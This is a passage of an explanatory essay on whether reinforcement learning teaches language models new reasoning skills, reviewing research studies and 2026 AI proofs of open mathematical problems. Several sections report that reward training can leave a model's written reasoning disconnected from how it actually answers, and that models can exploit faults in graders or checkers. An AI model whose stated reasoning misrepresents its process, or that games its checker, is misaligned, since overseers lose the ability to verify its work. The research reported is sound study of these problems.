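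The answers a model writes during training explain only part of the difference. Mao and colleagues took OLMo at the end of its main pretraining and again 5 billion tokens later, and trained both versions on the same answers with the same coin tosses. When the earlier version had written the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average, while the later one gained 4.5. When the later version had written them, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points respectively. The same update can therefore help one network more than another, because its effect depends on what the network's parameters already do.

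### When the reasoning does not produce the answer

Even a reward for correct answers does not depend on how the model reached them. Wen and colleagues, who proposed CoT-Pass@K, had already found faulty reasoning behind many correct answers after RLVR. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) also asked whether the model uses the reasoning it writes and whether someone else could use that reasoning to reach the answer.

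To measure whether the model uses its chain of thought, they cut the chain off after each token and made the model answer immediately. They compared the probability of its original answer at each point with the probability after the full chain, then averaged the differences to get a score. If the model gives 72 a probability of 99% before writing anything about Natalia's clips, cutting the chain makes almost no difference, so the score is close to zero. If 72 becomes likely only after the model has worked out that she sold 24 clips in May, the score is higher.

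They measured whether someone else could use the chain by deleting its final answer and giving the rest to GPT-4o mini, once with the question and once without. The chain scored 1 if GPT-4o mini gave the same answer both times. A chain that contains only a plan to work out each month and add them up would usually score 0, because nobody could answer from it without the question.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on each of 40 tasks, including arithmetic, geometry and puzzles. The model's use of its reasoning fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. The reasoning became less useful to GPT-4o mini on 17. Accuracy often improved anyway. On a task that involved rotating and cropping grids of numbers, the model got more answers right while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

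For tasks that ended with low scores on both measures, Yu and colleagues repeated the training without any chain of thought. Accuracy was about the same, with an average difference of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. On tasks where at least one score was high, models trained with a chain of thought did better by 0.18. Both measures rose reliably only where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points. This makes sense if rewarding answers encourages written reasoning only when the model needs it to get the answer.

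A model with a low score may still have reasoned well, because it may have worked out the answer before writing anything, as Claude 3.5 Haiku could when it added 36 and 59. In that case, readers can't reliably use the chain to check how the model got there. Unsound reasoning can also score high, since GPT-4o mini can reach the same wrong answer twice. The main results show that rewarding answers can leave the reasoning unused, but they come from a small model and don't show that this usually happens in the leading models of 2026.

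Yu and colleagues found two ways to make a model use its own reasoning more and to make that reasoning more useful to another model. In the first, before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on explanations written by OpenAI's o3-mini, leaving out the final answers. They tried this on eight puzzle tasks with scores near zero. With 64 examples, the model's use of its own reasoning reached about 0.4 after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.05 without examples. The usefulness of the reasoning to GPT-4o mini rose from below 0.1 to about 0.65. Accuracy also improved. The second method adds either measure to the reward for a correct answer. This improved both measures and kept accuracy about the same, but it didn't reliably help on tasks the model could hardly ever solve.

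### Rewarding proofs and using models as judges

In early tests, models seemed much better at producing answers than at reasoning. In 2024, researchers at Apple found that adding one irrelevant sentence to a school math problem lowered models' scores by up to 65%. Neither that result nor the very low scores on Olympiad proofs in early 2025 describes the best models now.

One way to get better proofs is to reward them directly. DeepSeek described such a method in November 2025 for its model DeepSeekMath-V2:

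1. Experts grade proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and DeepSeek trains a grading model to predict their grades and list the faults in each proof.
2. Another model checks that the listed faults are real. Otherwise the grading model could earn its reward by giving the right grade for invented reasons.
3. The model that writes proofs also assesses its own work. Its reward is 0.76 times the proof's grade plus 0.24 times the accuracy of its self-assessment.

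If the model writes a worthless proof, it earns 0 for claiming that the proof is perfect and 0.24 for correctly identifying the faults. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The model therefore has an incentive to find and fix its mistakes, and to admit those it can't fix. Plain RLVR provides no such incentive, because a failed proof earns 0 whether or not the model admits the faults. Rewarding honest self-assessment could also reduce the model's tendency to "prove" false statements.

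However, the method depends on the grading model. A flawed proof that the grader accepts earns the same reward as a sound one. A formal checker like the one AlphaProof used avoids this problem for proofs written in Lean. *Checking the Checkers* points out that a model can exploit a fault in its checker only if it can produce the kind of answer that triggers the fault. Stronger models are more likely to produce such answers, so the grading has to improve as models do.

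Developers also use models as judges when an answer is too complicated for a simple program to mark, such as a matrix or an equation that can be written correctly in many forms. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) examined 168 cases in which OpenAI's o3 and a widely used rule-based checker disagreed about whether two answers were equivalent. Human judgments agreed with o3 in 94% of them. This isn't o3's overall accuracy, because the sample leaves out any mistakes that o3 and the checker both made.

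Aggarwal and colleagues trained four small models on problems whose answers are equations, sets, matrices and similar objects. The problems came from a collection of 248,000 such problems, and a model judged the answers. Average scores on a new test of such problems rose by 7 to 18 percentage points. The models also improved on the AIME and on multiple-choice science questions, although the training included neither format.

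Open-answer questions also prevent a model from working backwards from the answer options. When Aggarwal and colleagues removed the options from a set of multiple-choice questions, the score of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B fell from 69% to 56%. In one case, the model had found the correct option by working backwards, but made false assumptions when it had to derive the answer itself. Some drop is normal, since guessing is also harder without options.

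A judge that only compares final answers still gives full marks to a faulty derivation that ends in the right matrix. Aggarwal and colleagues also trained a model to compare several responses to the same problem by reasoning about them. Using its judgments as rewards worked better than rule-based checking on their mathematics and physics tests. The model can also judge responses without a reference answer, but then the accuracy of the reward is limited by the model's own mathematical ability.

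## Experiments on skills the model did not have before

After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 29 GSM8K problems that it had previously got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that the base model, given 64 attempts at each problem, solved all 29 at least once. The training had therefore only made existing solutions more reliable. But school problems like these contained little that was new to the model.

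### Why ordinary tests can't settle the question

To show that a skill is new, researchers have to know that the base model lacked it, and they can't search trillions of tokens of pretraining text for every form a method might take. Total scores also don't show which problems a model gained or lost. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but the model stopped solving a larger number of others, so the total fell. These counts depend partly on luck, because a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has only about a 40% chance of solving it within 256.

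Invented tasks avoid much of this difficulty. Researchers can decide what the model learns before it receives any reward, generate problems at each level of difficulty, and choose answers that are almost impossible to guess.

### Combining string functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented tasks using 25 short programs with meaningless names, each of which changes a string of characters. One program, func_16, deletes any character that repeats the one before it, so "aab" becomes "ab". Another, func_15, puts brackets around each character, so "ab" becomes "«a»«b»". Applying func_16 and then func_15 to "aab" gives "«a»«b»". In the opposite order, the brackets separate the two a's, so func_16 deletes nothing and the result is "«a»«a»«b»".

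The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in two stages. First, they gave the model the code of each function and had it work out the output for various strings. They then fine-tuned the model on its correct solutions with the code removed, so that it had to memorise what each function did. In the second stage, they gave the model only the function names and a reward of 1 for the right final string. They tested it on functions that it had not practised in this stage.

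As a control, they fine-tuned another copy on correct solutions to the same two-function problems, without reinforcement learning. The results were very different:

| Second stage of training | Score with two functions | Score with three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for single functions | below 25% | near 0% |
| Fine-tuning on solutions with two functions | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reward for two functions | 64% | 27% |

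The model rewarded for combining two functions also solved about 15% of problems that combined four. On problems with five, it led the starting model by only 4 points when each had one attempt, but by about 25 points when each had 1,024. On standard benchmarks, by contrast, the starting model usually catches up when given more attempts, as it did here on problems with one or two functions. A benchmark made mostly of easy problems could therefore fail to show a new skill.

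The reason the control did so badly is less clear. With rewards of 1 and 0, the plain policy gradient amounts to fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers, so GRPO and the control's method are closely related. But GRPO also makes wrong answers less likely, and it used fresh answers over hundreds of steps, while the control had six rounds of fine-tuning. Either difference could matter, so the experiment is better evidence for this way of training than for some special property of reward.

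The errors also suggest that part of the gain may have come from reversing an effect of the earlier fine-tuning rather than from learning a new skill. Before the second stage, more than half of the model's answers to three-function problems ignored the combination entirely. After training with rewards for two functions, none did, and most of the remaining mistakes were in working out a single function. Llama had probably combined functions in ordinary code long before this experiment, and fine-tuning on single functions may have taught it to handle only one. One could check this by giving the original Llama the code for several functions and seeing how well it combines them.

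Yuan and colleagues then tested the models on Countdown, the number game in which Llama had learned less than Qwen. A model fine-tuned on the basics of Countdown solved 17% of problems with three numbers. Rewarding it for combining string functions raised this to 35%, although it received no rewards for Countdown. The same string training did not help a model that had not learned the basics of the game. A habit of working through several steps apparently transferred, but it helped only where the model knew how to do each step.

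### Practising the parts separately

Later studies mostly agree that training a model on separate skills doesn't teach it to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) compared rewarding skills separately with rewarding tasks that combined them. Rewarding skills separately often improved those skills but did not reliably help with the combined tasks. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reports an experiment that removed 8 of 24 basic skills from the reinforcement learning problems. Putting them back as isolated exercises helped little with longer combinations, but including them in combinations restored much of the lost performance.

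*Composition-RL* (2026) applied the idea to existing problems with checkable answers by joining them into longer ones. For example, a combined problem could ask for Natalia's total sales and then use that number in a second calculation. After training on problems made from two others, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 69% of problems made from three, compared with 40% after training on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the scores were 78% and 58%.

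A model also needs a suitable method for carrying out the steps. *Select and Improve* (2026) fine-tuned models to reason forwards from the given facts, backwards from the goal, or in either direction, and then trained them with reward. Some problems suited forward reasoning and others suited backward reasoning. The models that knew one method improved on longer problems that suited it, but hardly at all on those that suited the other method, which reward didn't teach them. The model that knew both methods learned from reward when to use each.

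### The coverage wall

Reward can also improve some parts of problem solving without improving others. *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving* (Qin, Park and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes planning the steps of a solution, executing them correctly, and verifying the result. For Natalia's problem, the plan is to halve the April sales to get the May sales, then add the two. A model that follows this plan but writes 48 + 24 = 74 has made an execution error.

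Researchers used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, then gave each model 64 attempts at every MATH-500 problem. GPT-4.1 mini judged whether each solution contained the necessary steps and carried them out correctly. Even the smallest model had a valid plan for most problems. Reinforcement learning mainly improved execution by reducing mistakes in elementary mathematics and logic, but it did not noticeably reduce errors in high-school mathematics.

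The gains came mostly on problems the models could already solve sometimes. On the test, the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved most, by about 35 points, on problems it had originally solved in 60% of attempts. It did not learn to solve any test problem it had never solved before. Qin and colleagues call this limit a coverage wall.

They attribute the limit to poor planning. This may be right for the hardest problems, but the average grades aren't evidence for it, because most of the plans were valid. Some of the plans may also have come from memory, since a related Qwen model had almost certainly memorized much of MATH-500.

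To find out what causes the wall, Qin and colleagues built a small artificial task that works like moving through a tree of possible solutions. Here is an invented example:

1. The question shows the symbols P, Q and R, and a starting state of 5.
2. One table, which the model has to learn, says that P followed by Q means action 3, and Q followed by R means action 1. Finding these actions is the planning.
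3. Another table says that action 3 changes state 5 to 8, and action 1 changes state 8 to 2. Applying the actions is the execution, and the answer is 2.

The question also contains hints that usually reveal the right action in the pretraining examples but not in later problems. A model can therefore do well in pretraining by following the hints instead of learning the first table. Similarly, a phrase in mathematical text may often appear beside a method without being a good reason to use it.

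GRPO again improved reliability much more than coverage, which here means the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. But coverage improved substantially when the researchers removed the misleading hints, reduced the number of possible actions, or supplied four times as many problems for reinforcement learning. This limit on coverage therefore depended on what the model had learned before and which problems it practised on. Even with these changes, coverage stayed below 100%. A model can also find many solutions to such a small task by trying actions at random, which is much less effective in real mathematics.

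### Training for longer and making more attempts

A few hundred training steps may be too few for a new skill to appear. In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) used about 16,000 hours of processor time to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. The 136,000 training problems covered mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Average scores rose by about 15 points in mathematics and 55 on the puzzles.

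Part of the gain on the puzzles came from formatting, because the original model kept putting answers in a box when the instructions asked for tags. On several of the harder puzzle types, the trained model often made no meaningful progress. Liu, Diao and colleagues attribute these failures to missing basic skills or background knowledge, and suggest more fine-tuning.

They kept the training going partly by resetting the reference model, which the KL penalty discourages the trained model from moving away from. In the earlier formula, with β = 0.2, training can multiply the model's odds of success by at most 148. If the trained model then becomes the new reference, the odds can grow by another factor of 148. Three such rounds could raise a success rate of one in a million to about 77%. These numbers don't describe the real run, which used a much weaker penalty, but they show why a limit set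 by one reference model need not be permanent. The model still has to produce some correct answers in the first round.

Further training of a later version stopped helping after about 3,000 steps. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued from that point with 512 attempts per problem instead of 16. For a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, this raises the chance of at least one success from 15% to over 99%. The mathematics score rose from 61.7 to 63.0 after 174 hours, while training with 16 attempts reached 62.0 after 134 hours. At roughly equal computing time, the average difference between the methods across more than 10,000 test problems was a third of a percentage point.

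This shows that the earlier plateau was not a fixed limit, but it isn't evidence of a new ability, because the scores measure only single attempts. Performance on some tasks did not improve with either method, perhaps because even 512 attempts were too few for the hardest problems.

### Starting with no successes

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, deliberately chose problems that the model could not solve. Their collection, DELTA, includes puzzles based on Manufactoria, an old computer game in which the player builds a factory to sort robots. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape. One kind of machine removes the colour at the front of the tape and sends the robot along a route that depends on that colour, and another adds a colour to the end. The researchers invented a text language for these factories and wrote new puzzles, so the model could not have seen either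 in pretraining. Each puzzle came with the rules of the language.

In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept only robots whose tape contains a certain sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles. These 12,800 failures suggest an average success rate below about one in 4,000. When the researchers rewarded the model only for a factory that sorted every test tape correctly, it learned nothing.

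They then changed the reward during training:

1. At first, a factory earned the share of test tapes that it sorted correctly. The model soon stopped improving at this, and fewer than 1% of its factories were fully correct.
2. From there, they switched back to rewarding only fully correct factories. For about 450 steps, the success rate stayed below 1%.
3. The success rate then rose suddenly, and the model ended up solving nearly all the test puzzles.

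Partial credit probably stopped helping because a bad factory can sort many tapes correctly. For instance, a factory that accepts every tape with at least two greens accepts all the right tapes and only some of the wrong ones. But the early training made complete solutions less rare. Each step used 768 attempts, so even if only one in 10,000 had succeeded, 450 steps would have produced about 35 successes.

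Partial credit from easier puzzles also worked, but only with the right kind of puzzle. After some basic training, practice at recognizing repeated colour patterns prepared the model for the sequence puzzles, while practice at treating the colours as digits and comparing numbers did not, although it was about as difficult. Jiang's proposed collection of Lean problems would therefore have to connect related skills as well as gradually get harder. On a harder family of Manufactoria puzzles, even partial credit never led to a complete solution.

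Another remedy is to show the model part of a solution. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a model that received a teacher's guidance on a few problems near the limit of its ability. Once some attempts succeeded, reward could reinforce them, and the model improved on the base model's pass@256 score more consistently than with ordinary RLVR. Baidu uses a similar method to train a large commercial model, adding partial outlines of solutions to hard problems and withdrawing them over time (*ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report*, 2026). These methods solve the problem of missing reward, but the new idea may come from the guidance. Partial credit in Manufactoria is stronger evidence for learning through reward, because the model receives only a score for how well its own factory works.

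Sun and colleagues also tested how far new skills transfer, using programs that simulate bouncing balls. After practising separate skills, such as moving containers and gravity, the model solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined them, compared with almost none before. This is an exception to the finding that practising skills separately is not enough to combine them. They suggest that pieces of code are easier to combine than steps of reasoning, because a program can often include both pieces with little change. The model still solved almost none of the problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as recognizing that a ball's path would repeat exactly.

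### Varying every stage of training

Xiang Yue had suggested that reinforcement learning is most likely to discover something on tasks that a model can partly solve. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, using small models with 100 million parameters. They generated all the training text, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. The problems resembled GSM8K, and their difficulty depended on the number of arithmetic operations, of which Natalia's problem has two. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, so a lucky guess did not count.

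Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. On problems of that size, reinforcement learning made the model more reliable but didn't improve its score with 128 attempts, whichever range of problems it trained on. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve occasionally, extended its range, even to problems with 15 to 20. The largest gain with 128 attempts was 42 percentage points. Training directly on problems far beyond the model's range helped much less.

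They then varied how much of the pretraining text came from a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. The examples from this setting had only two operations each. When these examples made up 0% or 0.1% of the text, reinforcement learning could not teach the model to solve problems in that setting. At 1%, it could, even for problems with 20 operations. The model had seen long calculations in the other setting, so the short examples taught it just enough to use that knowledge in the new one.

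Mid-training, an extra round of prediction on selected text between pretraining and reinforcement learning, can also supply this preparation. Zhang, Neubig and Yue used problems with 11 to 14 operations for both stages and kept the total computation fixed. On problems of that length, the models did best with mostly mid-training and a little reinforcement learning. On longer problems, a little mid-training followed by mostly reinforcement learning worked better, and it beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8%. Rewarding correct intermediate steps as well as the answer added another 4% to 5% on the longer problems when each model had one attempt.

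These results help explain why studies of reinforcement learning disagree. A study that tests only familiar problems will find sharpening, and one that trains on problems far too hard for the model may find no effect. But the results come from a tiny model trained on one kind of arithmetic, so they don't show the useful range of difficulty for a large model working on research mathematics.

### Learning to reason by reward from the start

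Pretraining may limit the methods a model will try, even if it provides the skills that reinforcement learning builds on. In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue that predicting human text encourages models to learn superficial patterns that are hard to undo with later reinforcement learning. They propose first using reward to teach models to reason, as AlphaZero learned Go, and adding language and factual knowledge later.

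The first evidence came from unusual programming languages. Brainf**k has only eight commands, and a program must build numbers largely by adding 1. To print the letter K, for example, it has to reach 75, the letter's standard character code. The models received the rules and some examples. With ten examples, GPT-4o printed two-letter words correctly 13% of the time, and o1 did so 65% of the time. None of the models could reliably sort a list of five items. In Befunge, whose programs run in different directions across a grid, most models could print words, but almost none of their programs for factorials or Fibonacci numbers worked.

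These results show that the 2024 models had trouble applying familiar algorithms in an unfamiliar language. They don't establish that pretraining was the cause, and o1 doesn't fit that proposal well. It did much better than the others in Brainf**k, even though it also started with ordinary pretraining before learning through reward.

Han and colleagues also compared training methods in Go on a small board. A program trained only by reward won 66% of its games against one that had first imitated expert players and then learned by reward with a KL penalty, which kept it close to the play it had imitated. When the penalty was stronger, the reward-only program won 92%. But they expect that without the penalty both methods could eventually reach the same standard in Go. The experiment therefore shows the harm of staying close to human play more clearly than any lasting harm from having learned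 it.

The researchers tested a language model on questions about which of four vectors is at right angles to a given one. Two vectors are at right angles if multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results gives 0, as with [−2, −1, 0] and [0, 0, 2]. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen 1.5B's score on new questions from 89% to 93%. When the researchers first fine-tuned the model on answers without written reasoning, its score on new questions after reinforcement learning was only 80%, although it got every training question right. The model had learned to answer immediately, so there was no written reasoning for reinforcement learning to reinforce.

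This is a good reason not to fine-tune a model on bare answers. It is weak evidence about pretraining, because both versions were pretrained, and pretraining data also includes worked solutions.

The main difficulty with starting from reward alone is finding the first success. Han and colleagues put the vocabulary of natural language at about 40,000 tokens, so a random five-token sequence has about a one in 10²³ chance of matching a particular answer. With a vocabulary of ten tokens, the chance is one in 100,000. They therefore suggest starting with small artificial tasks and gradually enlarging the vocabulary. They also propose storing knowledge in a separate memory and having the model retrieve a little at a time.

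Such a model might become excellent at its small tasks without learning anything useful for language or ordinary mathematics. Han and colleagues acknowledge this risk, and that generating so much training data through trial and error would take a lot of resources. They can take some encouragement from the Countdown result, since a skill learned on strings transferred to arithmetic. But the skill transferred only after the model had learned the basics of Countdown by supervised training, and both tasks used a model that already knew language.

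### What the successes had in common

In every language-model experiment where reward clearly extended the range of problems a model could solve, the model already had the basic skills or could read the necessary rules in the question. It could also earn a first reward through occasional success, partial credit or easier problems that used related skills. The training problems also rewarded using the skills together, although the separate exercises in code were sometimes enough.

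Manufactoria is unusually clear evidence that an incentive is not enough. A correct factory would have earned the full reward from the start, and the model's later success shows that it could learn to build one, but it learned nothing until partial credit brought it close enough to succeed. Manufactoria is also evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning can only sharpen skills the model already has, because the base model almost never solved these puzzles.

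If training lets the model solve chains of functions that it almost never solved before, it has gained a new ability in the ordinary sense of the word, even if it already knew every function. The 25 string functions can form nearly 10 million chains of five, far too many for the model to have practised each one. Mathematicians also build proofs from familiar steps, and finding the right combination is often the whole difficulty.

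Teaching a model basic skills is different from teaching it to combine them. Yuan and colleagues leave open whether reinforcement learning could teach the functions and how to combine them at the same time, without supervised training first. The failures on repeating ball paths show that a model can become good at combining what it knows and still miss an idea that would make the problem easy.

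## What AI proofs of open problems show

A sceptic may accept that reward taught a model to build factories that sort toy robots in Manufactoria, but consider the task unimportant. Open problems in mathematics matter to people, and a model can't have memorised a solution that nobody has written. In February 2025, Cole Wyeth wrote that language models had never proved a theorem anyone cared about, and that mathematics would give clear-cut evidence on the question.

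Thane Ruthenis doubted at the time that reasoning models would achieve much even in mathematics. Ruthenis thought they might give mathematicians faster feedback on conjectures, or might solve famous problems such as the Riemann hypothesis, in which case mathematicians might find hints of new theories in the proofs. But Ruthenis called the second possibility very speculative, because the models of early 2025 could barely solve problems that should have been shallow for them. Even a model that succeeded would have learned from a checker that rewards proofs, and no checker can measure the value of a new framework.

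### The Olympiad medals of 2025

In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for a gold medal. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) attributes how little this revealed to bad luck. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rated the difficulty of the five solved problems between 5 and 25, and the sixth at 50. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 in another contest, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. The 2025 Olympiad had no problem rated between 25 and 50 that could have revealed a moderate advance.

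The models had mainly become more reliable. They were allowed one submission per problem, and they wrote five proofs without a logical gap. The sharpening claim predicts this sort of gain. A UCLA professor reported getting a gold-medal result from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already on sale, by organising its attempts better, without further training.

### A counterexample in geometry

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had settled a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem is to find the largest number of pairs that can be exactly one unit apart among n points on a plane. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n.

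Erdős found more pairs by using longer distances within the grid. In a grid of whole numbers, each point has 12 others at a distance of 5, because 25 equals 5² + 0² and also 3² + 4², in either order and with plus or minus signs. If you shrink the grid to a fifth of its size, those distances become 1, and a large grid contains about 6n pairs. The distance √1105 gives each point 32 neighbours, or about 16n pairs. Further increases need larger grids, so the number of pairs grows only like n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant, and the exponent falls towards 1 as n grows. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount.

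OpenAI's model proved that some arrangements can. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, published a shorter version of the proof with comments by nine mathematicians. In outline, it works like this:

1. Treat the grid point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. Among these numbers, the prime 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, whose distance from zero is exactly 1.
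2. Each prime that splits offers a choice between its factors, and the choices multiply. Erdős's grid gets more unit distances by using more primes.
3. The model kept the primes fixed and moved to larger and larger number systems, in which the same primes split into more and more factors. Every extra pair of factors offers another choice.
4. In a larger system, factorisation can fail in more ways and the points can lie further apart, which may cancel the gain. The model used "class field towers", sequences of number systems in which both costs stay under control.
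5. Each system supplies points in a space of many dimensions. The proof keeps those in a bounded region and projects them onto a plane.

The gain persists as the number of points, n, grows because n and the number of neighbours per point both grow exponentially. Suppose that the f-th system gave n = 1,000^f points, each with 2^f neighbours at distance 1. Since 2 is about 1,000^0.1, every point would have about n^0.1 neighbours, however large n became. The real exponent is much smaller. In the short version of the proof, it exceeds Erdős's conjectured limit by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough to refute the conjecture. Will Sawin of Princeton has since raised the excess to 0.014.

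### What the model contributed

Most of the proof's parts were already in the literature. Alon and colleagues trace one key step to Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, and number theorists had used class field towers to build codes and sphere packings. The new idea was to let the size of the number system grow without limit in a problem about points on a plane.

Sawin explained why mathematicians would easily miss this. The natural first attempt is to replace the numbers a + bi with one larger number system and keep it fixed. Every such system gives Erdős's bound again, so the choice appears not to matter. Jacob Tsimerman, who had briefly looked for a counterexample, thought of letting the systems grow but found the idea "very scary" because such constructions are hard to control and often fail. Most people who worked on the problem believed Erdős was right and were trying to prove it.

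Most of the model's chain of thought was a search for a counterexample. According to the number theorist Arul Shankar, the model moved quickly through ideas from many areas, then worked out the details methodically once it reached the crucial one. In one passage, it considered that the enormous size of some algebraic constructions might be a source of counterexamples and not just a nuisance. Shankar concluded that such models can have original ideas. The breeding comparison predicts this kind of result, a new combination of parts that all existed beforehand.

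Tim Gowers, who runs a group on automatic theorem proving at Cambridge, suggested measuring how hard such a combination is to find by the length of the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof. If the hints take k bits to write down, someone without them could try all 2^k possibilities, or about a thousand for 10 bits and a trillion for 40. Gowers thought the unit distance proof needed few hints. An expert might reconstruct most of it after being told to look for a counterexample, to build on the standard grid, and to try number systems of increasing size while keeping the primes small.

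He misheard the news at first and thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether mathematicians' work would soon be over, and was relieved to learn that the model had instead found a counterexample. He thought a computer might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but he expected a proof to need a major new idea. Even so, he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation, and he bet that progress would not level off soon.

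Melanie Matchett Wood was more cautious. She believed that the experts who studied the proof could have found the counterexample if someone had brought them together and asked them to look for one. She also pointed out that one success does not show how often models have wrongly claimed a proof.

### Hundreds of results

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 answered part of both objections. In August, the company had announced results on ten problems without saying how many others it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that this time OpenAI set the model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372, or 9%. OpenAI described 63% of those as fully solved, or roughly 6% of the problems attempted. Within four days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. The model failed on most of the problems, but luck alone doesn't explain how it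 solved more than 200.

Counterexamples made up only 21% of the results, so Gowers's reason for relief no longer held less than five months later. One of the proofs concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. According to the Riemann hypothesis, all the relevant zeros lie on the centre line of a strip. Mathematicians had ruled them out only in a thin region that narrows along the strip's edges. The model proved that there are none within an eighth of the strip's width of either edge. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the full hypothesis.

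Later in October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI described the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The theorem implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. The Kakeya conjecture is about how little room is needed to turn a needle, and humans had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

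djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had fallen in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples accounted for a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. If AI had been picking off conjectures that happened to be false, its share should have been higher than the human one.

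### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous of the 32 is the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes compiling all 175,187 files and running them through two independently written checkers, which found no errors.

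This proof involved much more human guidance than the unit distance result. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simplified setting, and found the right place to apply them to the real problem. After that, Alpöge wrote, Claude "far outpaced" its human partner.

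Alpöge's example concerns an older argument by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a version of the hypothesis for a simpler kind of number system. Stepanov's method counts a zero several times, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians.

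Most forecasters had expected the problem to last much longer. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that Terence Tao of UCLA had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come around 2050. In March, Tao had said that mathematicians prize the hypothesis partly because a proof would almost certainly require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If he was right, the proof contains one or the other, but Williams reports that it is still too long and rough for anyone to tell how much its ideas will help elsewhere. Mathematicians knew that the proof was correct before they understood it. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein had a readable guide of 265 pages, which still rested on 13 statements that it did not prove.

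### Which ingredient deserves the credit

Models have now passed Wyeth's test by proving theorems that a great many people care about, and the claim that they cannot do research mathematics is false. By July 2026, before most of these results, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* had already described the unit distance proof and others like it as an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to research. Less than a year earlier, Epoch AI had found little to learn from the Olympiad medals.

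The cause of these results is much harder to identify, because the systems combine pretraining, reinforcement learning and long computation on each problem, and some also coordinate many copies of a model in a search. To separate their effects, a company would have to vary one at a time, for example by giving the unit distance problem to the same model before and after reinforcement learning, with thousands of attempts each. That would test the sharpening claim directly, but no company has published such a comparison for any of these proofs.

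The companies have disclosed more about search. OpenAI stated that the unit distance proof came from a general-purpose model that it had not trained specifically for mathematics or set up to search through proof strategies. It also measured how the success rate on this problem changed with the computation used per attempt. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports the company's statement that almost all the October results came from a single agent and a single prompt. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computation, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Many open problems therefore don't require a large team of agents. The partial result on the zeta function is an exception, since OpenAI said it did not come from the standard procedure.

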